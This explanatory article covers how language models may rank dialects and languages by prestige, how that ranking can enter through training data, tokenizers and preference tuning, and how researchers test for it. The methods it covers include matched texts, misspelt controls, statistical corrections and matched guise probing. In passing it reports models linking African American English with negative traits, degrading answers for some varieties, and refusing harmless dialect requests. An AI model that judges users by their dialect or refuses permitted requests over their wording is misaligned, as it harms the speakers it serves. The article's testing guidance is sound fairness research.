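# How AI language models rank languages and dialects, and how to test for it

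## What language prestige is and how a model can learn it

Language prestige is the social standing that a community gives to a way of speaking. People treat some ways of speaking as correct or educated and others as ignorant or crude. They extend these judgements to the speakers, who may lose a job or a flat as a result. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from text that people wrote and then from people's judgements of the models' answers. They can learn to rank ways of speaking from either source. Researchers have therefore begun to test whether models rank languages and dialects, and whether such a ranking follows prestige or another factor, such as the amount of text available in each.

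Linguists call any language, dialect or national standard a "variety" because the term leaves its status open. The line between language and dialect is mostly social and political, according to the Linguistic Society of America's *Resolution on the Oakland "Ebonics" Issue* (1997), which gives two examples. People refer to the different kinds of Chinese as dialects, although their speakers often cannot understand each other, and to Swedish and Norwegian as separate languages, although their speakers generally can.

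### Prestige and the idea of a standard

Ways of speaking get their prestige from the people who use them. Milroy (2007), in *The Ideology of the Standard Language*, compares "He was a man what didn't believe nothing" with "He was a man who didn't believe anything". Most English speakers think the second is better, but nothing in the language makes it so. *Seen* could have become the standard past tense of *see*, and then *I seen it* would be correct and *I saw it* a mistake. Speakers tend to give prestige to the usage of the higher social classes and stigmatize that of the lower classes. But according to Milroy, the standard is largely set by people who communicate widely for a living, such as lawyers, journalists and business people, rather than by those at the very top of society. These people also produce a lot of text, so the effects of prestige and text quantity on a model will be hard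 to separate.

Since prestige is an attitude, it changes with the audience. The textbook chapter *Human Language and Language Science* gives the example of a speaker whose English is looked down on in Britain but may be thought very fancy in Canada. Prestige also changes over time. Curzan, Queen and colleagues (2023), in *Language Standardization & Linguistic Subordination*, point to two American films. In 1940 Katharine Hepburn used north-eastern speech to play an heiress, and in 1954 Marlon Brando used New York speech to play a lower-class man.

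Researchers measure these attitudes by asking people. The linguist Dennis Preston had 76 young white students from southern Indiana rank the fifty states, New York City and Washington DC by how correct the English is there. Rosina Lippi-Green reports the results in her chapter *The standard language myth*. The students ranked Mississippi last, and agreed about it more closely than about anywhere else. They disagreed most about New York City, and ranked their own region among the best. These students don't represent the whole country, but claims about prestige need to be checked against surveys of this kind. From here on, a "stigmatised variety" means one that such studies find is widely looked down on.

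The rankings rest on standard language ideology, the belief that one variety is correct and the others are errors. Lippi-Green defines it as a bias towards "an abstracted, idealized, non-varying spoken language", and names schools, the media and the courts among the institutions that promote it. In the fuller definition that Curzan and colleagues use, dominant institutions impose this ideal, model it on written language and draw it mainly from upper-middle-class speech.

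The word "abstracted" matters because attempts to find the standard in actual usage tend to be circular. Merriam-Webster's 1993 dictionary defined standard English partly by the usage of the educated, and its pronunciation editor looked for that usage in talk shows, interviews, news and weather reports. In *The standard language myth*, Lippi-Green objects that few people get on the air, whatever their education, so choosing broadcasts had already determined whose speech would count. The same objection applies to anyone who assembles text to train a model.

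A standard language is still useful. Milroy compares it to standard weights and measures because people understand it over a wider area than any local dialect and can use it for law, commerce and science. In their 1997 resolution, the linguists also acknowledged that Americans benefit from learning Standard English. So a chatbot's reply in Standard American English (SAE), the variety that US schools teach and most US publishers use, is not by itself evidence of contempt for anyone.

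### Stigmatised varieties have rules

Linguists reject the idea that nonstandard varieties are the standard with mistakes in it. Their best-known statement on this concerns African American English (AAE), the variety that many Black Americans use and that some writers call AAVE or Ebonics. In December 1996 the school board of Oakland, California, recognised AAE as the language of many of its pupils. In *Suite for Ebony and Phonics*, the linguist Rickford records that Americans then called it "lazy English", "bastardized English" and "fractured slang" in e-mails. The Linguistic Society of America answered that AAE is "systematic and rule-governed like all natural speech varieties".

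Two features show what that means. Both involve the copula, the verb *to be* in its linking and helping uses. The glosses are Rickford's.

| AAE | SAE equivalent | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| He runnin. | He is running. | It is happening now. |
| He be runnin. | He is usually running. | It happens habitually. |

The AAE sentences differ in meaning, so it is a mistake in AAE to say *he be runnin* of a man on his first run. SAE has no verb form for the distinction and needs an adverb such as *usually*. Habitual *be* also has limits on its use. Lisa Green's survey chapter *African American English* gives the example "Baptismal pools be behind the choir stands", which is good AAE because it describes how churches in general are arranged. The sentence would not be good AAE if it were about a single pool, because a pool stays where it was built.

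Dropping the copula follows rules too. Pullum, in *African American Vernacular English Is Not Standard English with Mistakes*, lists them in detail. Speakers can leave out *is* or *are* in an unstressed present-tense statement, but they keep the past tense (*I was cool*), the first person (*I'm all right*), the form *ain't*, habitual *be*, and any copula that comes at the end of a phrase. Hence *How you doin'?* is fine, while nobody says *What it?* for *What is it?*

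*Contraction, Deletion, and Inherent Variability of the English Copula* (Labov, 1969) provided much of the early evidence, drawn mainly from recordings of groups of boys and of working-class adults in Harlem. Speakers kept the verb in *I'm* in well over 99 per cent of cases. One speaker said "It always somebody tougher than you are", dropping the copula after *it*, where the rules allow it, and keeping the final *are*, where they do not. SAE shortens the same verb under similar conditions, so speakers say *he's my brother* but not *tougher than you're*. Russian, Hungarian and Arabic leave the verb out in some sentences.

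A teacher or a model that marks *he be runnin* as broken English is therefore making a factual error, whatever the social effect. Not all Black Americans talk this way. Rickford finds the distinctive tenses more often among working-class speakers and adolescents, and more often in conversation than in writing, so text underrepresents AAE.

### How a ranking can enter during training

Developers build a model in stages, and a social ranking could enter at any of them.

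Developers begin by collecting text, much of it from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and filtering out pages they consider spam, offensive or badly written. The amount of text available for training in a language is called its resource level, and it often doesn't match the number of speakers. *Standard Language Ideology in AI-Generated Language* (Smith, Fleisig and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that 60 per cent of online content is in English, which 17 per cent of people speak. *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe* (Khanna and Li, 2025) contrasts Javanese, which has more than 69 million speakers but little presence on the platforms that supply training text, with Icelandic, which has about 320,000 speakers and a disproportionately large presence. Filtering can widen these gaps because lists of banned words remove non-standard English more often than standard English.

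Before training, a program called a tokenizer splits the text into pieces called tokens, which are all the model works with. Tokenizers usually build their vocabulary from letter sequences that are frequent in a sample of text, so common words stay nearly whole in languages with plenty of text. Platzgummer, McCrae and Ahmadi (2026), in *Versteasch du mi?*, give an example from BERT, an early language model. Its tokenizer splits *tokenization* into *token* and *ization*, but splits the Irish equivalent, *ionchomharthú*, into five pieces, of which only the first, *ion*, is a meaningful part of the word. A dialect word in an unfamiliar spelling may be broken up in the same way. The model then has less information about the word, and customers who pay by the token pay more to say the same thing.

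In pretraining, the model predicts the next token over a huge amount of text, and each error adjusts its internal numbers slightly. It learns grammar, facts and attitudes because all of them help it predict. Web crawls collect text like those e-mails about "lazy English", which state the ranking explicitly. But a model can also learn the ranking from text that never states it. If most of the characters who speak a dialect in stories are criminals, the model predicts those stories better once it links the dialect with crime.

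Pretraining produces a model that continues text. Supervised fine-tuning turns it into an assistant. People or other models write good answers to sample requests, and developers train the model to imitate them. If every sample answer is in SAE, even when the request is in another variety, the model learns to answer in SAE. Developers also include examples of requests to refuse. If dialect appears mainly in those examples, the model could learn to treat the dialect itself as a warning sign.

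In the next stage, preference tuning, raters see two answers to the same request and choose the better one. In the older method, developers use these choices to train a reward model, a separate model that gives any answer a numerical score, and then adjust the assistant so that its answers score higher. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the assistant directly on the pairs, making the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. With either method, a rater who chooses the more "proper" of two equally good answers passes that preference about language on to the model.

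Ugwuanyi (2026), in *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes*, argues that developers typically tell annotators to put correctness, accuracy and consistency first, and that these instructions promote standard English. He cites interviews in which annotators from India, Kenya, Nigeria and elsewhere described quality rules that filtered out their own English. This evidence makes it plausible that models learn language prestige through annotation, but it doesn't show how often raters favor standard English or how much models learn from it.

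Guesses about where a model's word choices come from can be unreliable. Commentators attributed ChatGPT's frequent use of *delve* to Nigerian annotators, with little evidence. Ugwuanyi checked a large corpus of online news and found *delve into* most frequent in Asian Englishes such as those of Malaysia, Hong Kong and India. Nigerian and Ghanaian English were not among the varieties that used it most. The commentators had business English in mind, not news text, so the check does not settle where ChatGPT's use of the word came from.

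### Where a ranking can show

A model that has absorbed a ranking could reveal it in five places, and a test of one tells little about the others.

- Judgements of speakers. Asked what sort of person wrote a text, or what job would suit them, the model may answer differently for AAE and SAE versions of the same message. Matched guise probing, a method adapted from the study of human attitudes, looks for this.
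- Quality of answers. The model may misunderstand a question in one variety, or reason less well about it.
- Variety of the reply. It may answer every question in SAE, or attempt the user's variety and produce a caricature. When a linguist asked ChatGPT-4 to put an academic abstract into Nigerian English, Ugwuanyi reports, the result drew heavily on Nigerian Pidgin, which is a different variety.
- Refusals. The model may turn down a harmless request because dialect words look offensive to it, or let a harmful one through in a language that its safety training hardly covered.
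- Scores given to text. Companies use models to grade essays, screen applications and rate other models' answers. A lower mark for the same content in another variety is a ranking in the plainest sense, and when the marks feed back into training it spreads.

### One claim and three explanations

Smith and colleagues argue that several of these effects are part of one problem, in which language models reproduce standard language ideology by treating SAE as the default and everything else as a departure from it. They call the problem structural and say that engineering fixes alone will not solve it. Ugwuanyi makes a similar argument about the Englishes of Africa and Asia, covering training data, benchmarks and annotation. He also discusses what the linguist Christian Mair calls the "standardisation paradox", that models may make English more uniform even though they learn from a wider range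 of Englishes than any schoolbook has drawn on.

The claim still needs testing. Smith and colleagues review other people's experiments and some of their own, while Ugwuanyi combines published studies with press and social media commentary. Both rely on the same experiment with ChatGPT, whose authors include all five of the Smith team. Smith and colleagues report that replies to non-standard varieties were 16 per cent worse for stereotyping and 22 per cent worse for demeaning content, but Ugwuanyi gives the figures as 19 and 25 per cent. The direction is the same in both, but this is only one experiment, and it does not establish why the replies were worse.

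There are at least three competing explanations for why a model treats some varieties worse than others. The prestige explanation is that the model has learned people's attitudes, which follow the standing of a variety's speakers, and applies them. The exposure explanation is that the model does worse on varieties for which it had less training text, and would do so even if everybody admired them. The spelling explanation is that the model has trouble with how the words are written, and handles *runnin* as it would a typing error.

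In people as well as models, differences in exposure to a dialect can cause large differences in understanding, even without prejudice. In African American English, a stressed *BIN* marks something that has long been true, so *She BIN married* means that she has been married for a long time and still is. Rickford gave this sentence to 25 Black and 25 white Americans and asked whether the woman was still married. 23 Black listeners and 8 white listeners correctly said yes. The other 17 white listeners had not heard the form often enough to understand it, but they need not have thought any less of the speaker.

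These explanations can be tested against each other because they predict different things. *He be running*, written with the final *g*, has no unusual spelling, so if a model rates its writer as less educated than the writer of *he is usually running*, spelling cannot be the reason. If random typing errors in SAE lower a score as much as dialect spellings do, the spelling explanation may be enough. The exposure explanation predicts errors and clumsy answers, but it does not obviously predict insults. If two varieties have similar amounts of text but different standing, only the prestige explanation predicts that the model will treat them differently.

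Prestige does not easily explain how ChatGPT handles British English. North Americans tend to hold the variety in high regard, but Ugwuanyi quotes Mair's finding that ChatGPT often reverts to American usage when told to keep to British. Although one linguist's experience is weak evidence, the cause is probably the amount of American text in the training data rather than stigma.

Low prestige and scarce data are hard to separate in practice, because low prestige keeps a variety out of schools and print, and so off the web. Khanna and Li argue that colonial history explains much of the shortage in this way, but it does not explain every case. Platzgummer and colleagues compare Kurdish, which has over 40 million speakers and a long history of political suppression, with the German dialects of South Tyrol in northern Italy, which some 300,000 people use every day with little hindrance. Language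 technology serves both badly. For South Tyrol, Platzgummer and colleagues attribute this more to the dialects' invisibility in the data than to political exclusion.

The right remedy depends on the cause. If the model has seen too little text in the variety, developers should collect more, ideally with the speakers' consent and help. If the problem is spelling, they should improve the tokenizer or train on text with deliberate misspellings, which has made models more reliable with dialect. Neither approach is likely to help much if the model has learned to rank the variety low, and more web text might make that bias worse by including more contempt for the variety. Developers would instead have to change what raters reward and what graders penalise, and until that worked, an employer would have good reason not to use the model on job applications.

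## Choosing the varieties and writing matched texts

Before running any model, the tester has to decide which varieties to compare and what ranking to expect, then write the same message in each variety without changing anything else about it. These choices largely determine whether the test can tell the effects of prestige, exposure and spelling apart.

### Fixing the expected ranking first

A tester who ranks the varieties by prestige only after seeing the results can make almost any result fit the ranking. Suppose a model treats Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore, better than Australian English. The tester could attribute this to prestige by citing Singaporeans who are fond of Singlish, or rule prestige out by citing Singaporeans who are ashamed of it.

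In *Answering in the User's Variety*, Kou, Li and colleagues (2026) studied convergence, the degree to which a chatbot's reply takes on features of the user's variety. Before the main runs, they used published attitude studies to sort six varieties into three tiers, with British English at the top, Australian English in the middle, and AAE, Singlish, Nigerian Pidgin and Appalachian English at the bottom as stigmatised varieties. They froze the tiers in a dated file, along with their predictions and the results that would refute each one. They reported that several predictions failed, including one that the gap between prestigious and stigmatised varieties would grow during preference tuning.

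These tiers give only a rough order. They combine separate studies, including ones on accents in Britain, Englishes in India, Singlish in Singapore and Appalachian speech in Kentucky, so probably no single group of people would endorse the whole ranking. Prestige changes with the audience, so a company testing a chatbot for Singapore would do better to rank every variety by Singaporean attitudes.

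The tiers are also coarse, which limits what a correlation with them can show. Kou and colleagues use Spearman's rank correlation, which compares two orderings and runs from 1 (the same order) through 0 (unrelated) to −1 (reversed). For OLMo-2-7B, an open model, the correlation between tier and convergence was 0.778 before any tuning and 0.845 after DPO. Four of the six varieties share the bottom tier, and with those ties the coefficient cannot exceed 0.845. It is 0.778 when British and Australian English swap places but still lead the rest. Both figures therefore show only that these two varieties came out ahead of the other four, which a random ordering would produce one time in 15.

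Another problem is that British and Australian English differ from SAE mainly in spelling in this experiment, while the other four varieties differ in grammar and vocabulary. A model might copy *colour* more readily than *he be runnin* for reasons unrelated to status, and Kou and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison does not separate the effect of prestige from that of the type of feature. A better set would include a prestigious variety with distinctive grammar.

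### Separating prestige from the amount of text

If the varieties are chosen carelessly, the more prestigious ones will also have more text, and no result can separate the effects of the two. Researchers can avoid this by including varieties with high prestige and little text, or the reverse. A small national standard language has high standing at home but little text, while a widely spoken stigmatised variety may have a lot of text, especially on social media.

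In this invented example, a tester picks six varieties and ranks them by prestige (1 is highest) and by share of web text (1 is largest). Two models then score the same messages in each variety. The gap is how many points a variety scores below a reference standard.

| Variety | Prestige rank | Web-share rank | Gap, model X | Gap, model Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, small national standard | 1 | 4 | 3 | 9 |
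| B, large national standard | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C, another small standard | 3 | 5 | 4 | 11 |
| D, rural dialect, rarely written | 4 | 6 | 9 | 14 |
| E, stigmatised city dialect, common online | 5 | 2 | 14 | 4 |
| F, stigmatised and widely spoken | 6 | 3 | 12 | 3 |

To calculate the rank correlation, the tester ranks the gaps from smallest to largest, finds the difference *d* between each variety's two ranks, then squares the differences and adds them up. For six varieties without ties, the correlation is 1 − Σ*d*²/35. Prestige and web share correlate at −0.03 in this set, so the tester can use it to tell their effects apart.

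Model X's gaps correlate at 0.89 with prestige and 0.09 with web share. It gives lower scores to E and F, which are common in its training data, and higher scores to A and C, which are rare there, as the prestige explanation predicts. Model Y's gaps correlate at −0.09 with prestige and 0.94 with web share, so exposure is the likely cause. If neither correlation were high, the tester should look at spelling, or at how much the texts in each variety differ from the standard. If both were around 0.6, both causes might contribute, but six varieties would be too few to tell. Even the 0.89 calls for some caution, because a random ordering of six varieties reaches that value about once in 60 tries.

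Web share is harder to measure for a dialect than for a language, because somebody has to recognise the dialect. Kou and colleagues ran automatic feature detectors over 162,842 opening messages in WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. When experts checked a sample of the hits, they confirmed 3 of 13 for AAE and none of 5 for Singlish. Code, names and templated prompts had triggered most of the others. Language models are not yet dependable at recognising dialects either. *DialectLLM* (Oh, Vicinanza and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on identifying varieties of English, and they often labelled Canadian and Philippine English as American. A tester who ranks dialects by amount of text should check a sample by hand and treat close ranks as ties.

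### Converting text by rule

The easiest way to make matched texts is to convert SAE automatically. *Multi-VALUE* (Ziems, Held and colleagues, 2022) introduced a widely used tool for this. It is based on eWAVE, an online atlas in which linguists have recorded how common 235 grammatical features are in different varieties of English. The tool has rules for 189 of these features and covers 50 dialects. Each rule parses a sentence, finds where the feature could occur and makes the change, for example turning *He speaks English* into *He speak English*. A rule is always applied if the atlas lists the feature as pervasive or obligatory in the dialect, 60 per cent of the time if the feature is in the middle range, and 30 per cent of the time if it is rare.

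Rule-based conversion keeps the content the same and costs almost nothing, and a tester can apply one rule at a time to see which feature changes a model's response.

Speakers checked 92 of the rules individually, on about 19,000 sentence pairs, and 74 were right more than 95 per cent of the time. Whole questions were less reliable, with speakers accepting 82.7 per cent of the converted questions in Chicano English and 66.1 per cent of those in Indian English, which had more changes per question. Each change adds a chance of error. If each rule is right 95 per cent of the time and the errors are independent, a sentence with eight changes comes out right only 66 per cent of the time. Some dialects were also checked by very few speakers. Ziems and colleagues recruited 29 speakers of Chicano English but only one of urban AAE.

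The number of changes varies between dialects for reasons that have little to do with how people write. In *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*, Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025) counted 76 features of at least "rare" frequency for Appalachian English in the atlas, 19 of them pervasive, and 32 for Chicano English, one of them pervasive. Many of their Chicano English prompts came out identical to the SAE originals, while some Appalachian prompts had so many changes that the researchers discarded them and tried again. If a model does worse on Appalachian English, the cause may be the larger number of changes. Testers should report changes per hundred words for each variety, and compare varieties at similar densities where they can.

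Heavy conversion can also exaggerate a gap. Ziems and colleagues had speakers correct the Indian English questions and compared the raw and corrected versions. The model BERT scored 77.2 on the SAE questions, 70.8 on the raw conversions and 72.3 on the corrected ones, so the raw conversions overstated the drop by about 30 per cent.

A converted sentence can be grammatical and still be something no speaker would say. Oh and colleagues asked native linguists to re-rate the atlas's features for their own varieties, and the new ratings matched the old ones only 34 per cent of the time. Their Irish annotators rejected as archaic the *thou* that an earlier converter had put into an Irish user's question. Grammar rules also don't change vocabulary, so they would never replace *linen closet* with the Irish *hot press*. Kou and colleagues added word lists to Multi-VALUE to cover vocabulary and spelling,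 but nobody rated the resulting requests for naturalness, so their results may not apply to what users of these varieties type.

Chatty messages also make better source text than encyclopaedia articles. *Metric-Construction Coupling Inflates Measured Synthetic Dialect Recovery* (2026) took dialect markers from spoken Korean and applied them to new sentences. The rules for adding them applied in formal written prose at only 39 per cent of the rate in real dialect, compared with 80 per cent in colloquial sentences.

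Some testers ask a language model to do the conversion instead. In *EnDive*, Gupta, Cheung and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o three example translations per dialect and had it rewrite benchmark questions. The output reads more smoothly, but the errors are harder to predict. Oh and colleagues found models changing *eggplant* to *aubergine* for Australians, who say *eggplant*, and reverting to SAE grammar even when told to avoid it. In one earlier project, a model wrote the guidance for a rule about verb tense, and its example accidentally dropped *yesterday*. As a result, the converting model deleted time expressions, changing *It rained on Monday* to *It has rained*. Using a model to write the dialect is also somewhat circular when the question is whether models caricature it.

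### Having people write it

For *Investigating African-American Vernacular English in Transformer-Based Text Generation*, Groenwold, Ou and colleagues (2020) sampled 2,019 tweets from a collection that researchers had gathered by location and vocabulary. They kept only tweets with at least a 99.9 per cent estimated probability of being AAE. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, then rewrote each tweet in SAE. The AAE half is therefore authentic, unlike AAE that a converter produces from SAE. Hofmann and colleagues used these pairs for matched guise probing.

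Harvey and colleagues argue that the pairs are unsuitable for that purpose because the rewriting changed more than dialect. The instructions told workers to correct punctuation, expand abbreviations and remove emoticons. Workers also removed contractions and swear words that they had been told to keep. In over 10 per cent of cases, the AAE tweet contained more swearing than its SAE partner. One tweet has hardly any AAE grammar, and its "translation" mainly changes *ppl* to *people* and *that's* to *that is*. A model that rates the writer of the original tweet lower may be responding to texting habits rather than dialect.

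The dataset is still useful despite this serious objection. A tester can drop the pairs that differ in swearing, return the SAE texts to lower case and restore their contractions. If the gap remains, formality and profanity are less likely to explain it. Harvey and colleagues suggest comparing the AAE tweets with other tweets from the same collection instead. That would even out the formality, but the tweets would be about different things.

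Native speakers can also write the dialect version themselves. Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks*, hired AAE speakers to rewrite more than 1,200 reasoning problems from SAE, keeping the meaning and the correct answer. The resulting dataset, ReDial, has both plausible grammar and plausible vocabulary, and any loss of accuracy on it is easy to score. But few people write logic puzzles in AAE, so the writers may stay close to the original or use more dialect features than they would in a message to a friend. One writer's habits can also be mistaken for features of the whole variety. Oh and colleagues tried to avoid this by recruiting three Nigerian annotators from different ethnic groups (Yoruba, Igbo and Hausa).

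It is probably best to use several of these methods for different purposes. Rules are good for isolating a feature, but claims about how a model will treat people require speakers' own writing. Similarly, Harvey and colleagues take results from converted prompts as evidence of bias against text in AAE or Singlish, but say that evidence of bias against Black Americans or Singaporeans has to come from prompts that people wrote. Whatever the method, the genre should be close to the intended use, because the type of text can affect the results. For example, it can change reward models' preference between AAE and SAE.

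### Checking that the meaning survived

If the two versions of a message differ in meaning, it is reasonable for a model to treat them differently. Elle (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, checked for such differences with an embedding model, a program that turns a text into a long list of numbers so that texts with similar content get similar lists. The usual measure of similarity between two lists *x* and *y*, treated as vectors, is the cosine of the angle between them, (*x*·*y*)/(‖*x*‖‖*y*‖), which is 1 when they point in the same direction.

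| Compared with the SAE text | Mean similarity |
|---|---|
| Multi-VALUE conversion, each of five dialects | above 0.98 |
| SAE tweet with some neighbouring letters swapped | 0.956 |
| AAE tweet from Groenwold and colleagues | 0.92 |
| SAE tweet with 15 per cent of letters dropped | 0.840 |
| SAE tweet translated into one of six languages | 0.534 to 0.872 |
| Unrelated text | about 0.41 |

Both kinds of dialect pair are far closer than unrelated texts, so most pairs are about the same thing. Elle also considered whether the embedding model was giving higher scores to text it could easily predict, and found no sign of this. The lower figure for tweets is expected, because workers removed swearing and rephrased whole clauses. The figure for Multi-VALUE is higher partly because each rule changes few words, and it doesn't measure whether the result is natural.

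Embedding models are also bad at detecting small words that reverse a meaning. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives two sentences about grant funding that differ only in the words *very well* and have a similarity of 0.96. Negating one raised the similarity to 0.98. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) tested several general-purpose models on a headline, its paraphrase and its negation, and most did not place the paraphrase clearly closer to the headline than the negation. AAE and Appalachian English both use multiple negation, so a bad conversion could add or drop a negative and still score 0.98. Differences of tense, such as the one between *She BIN married* and *She has been married*, are just as easy to miss.

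A high score therefore rules out little beyond gross mismatches, so speakers of the variety have to check the pairs for subtler differences. Groenwold and colleagues had speakers judge 156 of the tweet pairs. Native AAE speakers judged that 90 per cent had the same intent, and people who switch between AAE and SAE judged that 95 per cent did. Based on the lower figure and the sample size, somewhere between 100 and 300 of the 2,019 pairs differ in meaning. It would be worth asking the same judges whether one version sounds ruder or more formal, since the pairs are matched least well on rudeness and formality.

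### Misspelt and informal controls

To test the spelling explanation, the tester needs SAE that is unfamiliar to a model but carries no social meaning. Elle made some by swapping, inserting or dropping letters at random. The misspellings should change the text about as much as the dialect does. Swapping letters changes a tweet less than AAE does, and dropping 15 per cent of the letters changes it more, according to the similarity scores above, so using both gives a comparison on each side of AAE. Elle then compared accuracy on AAE with accuracy on each kind of misspelt SAE.

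Random errors are still an imperfect match, because dialect spelling isn't random. *Runnin* is a conventional form that a model has met many times, while *rnuning* is not. A more exact control crosses grammar with spelling:

| | Standard spelling | Dialect spelling |
|---|---|---|
| SAE grammar | He is usually running. | He is usually runnin. |
| AAE grammar | He be running. | He be runnin. |

A gap between the columns comes from spelling, and a gap between the rows comes from grammar. If only the bottom right cell scores badly, the model is responding to the combination of spelling and grammar, which may be what leads it to classify the writer as a speaker of AAE.

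Harvey and colleagues crossed dialect with carelessness in a similar way when they tested Rufus, Amazon's shopping chatbot. They wrote each prompt in SAE and five other dialects, then made four versions of each: unchanged, in lower case, in lower case without punctuation, and the last of these with typing errors added. The resulting 720 prompts were enough to test whether typing errors do more harm in a dialect than in SAE. Kou and colleagues added an informal and a formal version in standard English. The informal version is particularly useful for comparison with tweets, because a model that marks down AAE and casual SAE by the same amount is reacting to casualness.

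### Comparing whole languages

Matching texts across languages requires translation, which introduces larger errors than converting between dialects. Machine translation generally does worst in languages with little text, so a tester who uses it on prompts may find a correlation between the model's ranking of languages and their share of the web that is caused by translation errors.

An embedding check is little help here, because a low score could mean either that the translation is bad or that the embedding model represents the language poorly. Similarities between Elle's tweets and their translations were as low as 0.534 across French, Chinese, Hindi, Polish, Khmer and Yoruba.

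The safest method is to have a professional translate each item and a second speaker check it against the original. A cheaper safeguard is to translate each prompt into the language and back, then test the model on the resulting English version too. If the model also does worse on that version than on the original English, translation damage accounts for at least part of the gap, though an undamaged English version doesn't prove that the translation it came from was good. Testers should also say which standard of the language the translator used, because results for standard German don't show how the model treats South Tyrolean dialect.

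### Testing many varieties at once

Researchers usually call a difference significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5 per cent of the time. If a study tests 20 varieties and there are no real differences, the probability of at least one "significant" result is 64 per cent, assuming the tests are independent. The results therefore need a correction for multiple comparisons, and the choice of correction can change the study's main finding.

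Suppose six varieties give *p*-values of 0.004, 0.009, 0.012, 0.021, 0.030 and 0.20. Without correction, five are below the 0.05 threshold. The Bonferroni correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests, which lowers the threshold to 0.0083, and only one passes. Holm's method compares the smallest value with 0.05/6, the next with 0.05/5 and so on, stopping at the first failure, and three pass. Both limit the chance of making even one false claim, but Holm's method misses fewer real differences. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false claims among all those made. It ranks the *p*-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest one that is no greater than its rank times 0.05/6, and accepts that result and all those ranked before it, so five pass.

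To correct for multiple comparisons, Harvey and colleagues used Benjamini–Hochberg, Kou and colleagues used Holm for some of their tests, and Elle used both Holm and Bonferroni. Benjamini–Hochberg suits a first screening of many varieties, where a false alarm only leads to a second look. Holm is better before announcing that a product discriminates against speakers of a particular variety. The number of comparisons should include every model and measure the tester tried, as well as every variety.

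An odd request will be odd in all six of its versions, so the versions are not independent evidence. Treating each one as a separate observation can make the margins of error too small. Kou and colleagues, who had 287 requests, estimated their uncertainty by resampling whole requests, keeping all the versions of each request together.

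## Testing how a model judges speakers

With matched texts, a tester can ask the model what sort of person wrote each one. Psychologists first did this with people. In *Evaluational Reactions to Spoken Languages*, Wallace Lambert and colleagues (1960) played Montreal students recordings of one passage in English and French, and had them rate each speaker on traits such as intelligence and kindness. The students didn't know that the same bilingual speakers had recorded both versions, or "guises", so differences between a speaker's two ratings came from the language. Even the French-speaking students rated the English guises higher on most traits.

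Later researchers used the technique with dialects. In one experiment, listeners judged a Black speaker more criminal, less educated and less trustworthy when the speaker gave an alibi in AAE than in SAE.

### From recordings to prompts

Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues adapted the technique to language models in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024) and called their version matched guise probing. Their March 2024 preprint, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, has a long supplement of results for each model.

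The researchers put a text into a prompt such as *A person who says "…" tends to be* and recorded the probability the model gave to each possible next word. The prompt never mentions race or dialect, so the test measures covert bias, meaning bias triggered by how a text is written. They used nine wordings of the prompt because small changes in wording can shift the probabilities.

The traits came from the Princeton Trilogy, a series of studies, begun in 1933, in which American students picked the five adjectives that best described an ethnic group. The original list has 84 adjectives. Hofmann and colleagues kept the 37 that every model they tested stores as a single token, including *lazy*, *brilliant* and *musical*.

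For *n* matched pairs, the association score of a trait is the mean log ratio of its probability after the AAE text and after the SAE text:

score = (1/*n*) Σ ln [ *p*(trait after AAE text *i*) / *p*(trait after SAE text *i*) ]

A positive score means the model links the trait more with AAE, and a negative score means a stronger link with SAE. The example below calculates the score for *lazy* from three pairs, using invented probabilities.

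| Pair | After AAE | After SAE | Ratio | Natural log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0030 | 0.0015 | 2.0 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.0012 | 0.0010 | 1.2 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 0.0008 | 0.0010 | 0.8 | −0.22 |

The mean of the logs is 0.22. Since *e* to the power 0.22 is about 1.24, *lazy* is typically about 24 per cent more likely after the AAE text. The ratio also cancels out how common the word is in general, but it doesn't show how likely the word was to begin with. A rise from one in a million to two in a million counts as much as a rise from 20 to 40 per cent, so a high score doesn't mean that the model would ever call the writer lazy.

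Hofmann and colleagues also ran the test on AAE and SAE tweets that were not translations of each other. This comparison is less controlled but closer to real use, since two job applicants rarely post the same message. Because the tweets were not paired, they averaged the probabilities for each variety and then took the log of the ratio of the averages. With the invented numbers above, that method gives 0.36 instead of 0.22, because the first pair has the largest probabilities and so affects the averages most.

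The researchers had to use this second formula for all of GPT-4's trait scores. OpenAI's interface returned only the five most likely words, so they restricted the model to the 37 adjectives and assumed that the adjectives outside the top five were equally likely. GPT-4's scores are therefore rougher than the other models'.

### Traits, jobs and verdicts

Hofmann and colleagues tested twelve versions of five models: GPT-2, RoBERTa, T5, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The models came out between 2019 and 2023, so the figures don't describe current chatbots. Only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had been trained with human feedback, the older form of preference tuning.

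The adjectives that GPT-4 linked most strongly with AAE were *suspicious*, *aggressive*, *loud*, *rude* and *ignorant*. For comparison, the researchers measured overt bias by naming the race in prompts such as *The Black person is*, with no dialect text. With these prompts, GPT-4's top five were *passionate*, *intelligent*, *ambitious*, *artistic* and *brilliant*. The other models also gave worse adjectives for the dialect than for the race, with one clear exception among the twelve versions. The smallest T5 linked AAE with *faithful* and *loyal* as well as *ignorant* and *suspicious*.

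The models' covert associations were closest to the stereotypes that students reported in 1933. On an agreement measure where 1 is a perfect match and a random ordering averages 0.16, GPT-3.5 scored 0.47 against the 1933 list and 0.23 against one from 2012. Hofmann and colleagues conclude that the models' stereotypes about AAE speakers are more negative than any that researchers have recorded in people. But the students were giving opinions about a named group, while the models were reacting to tweets. Showing people the same tweets would make the comparison fairer.

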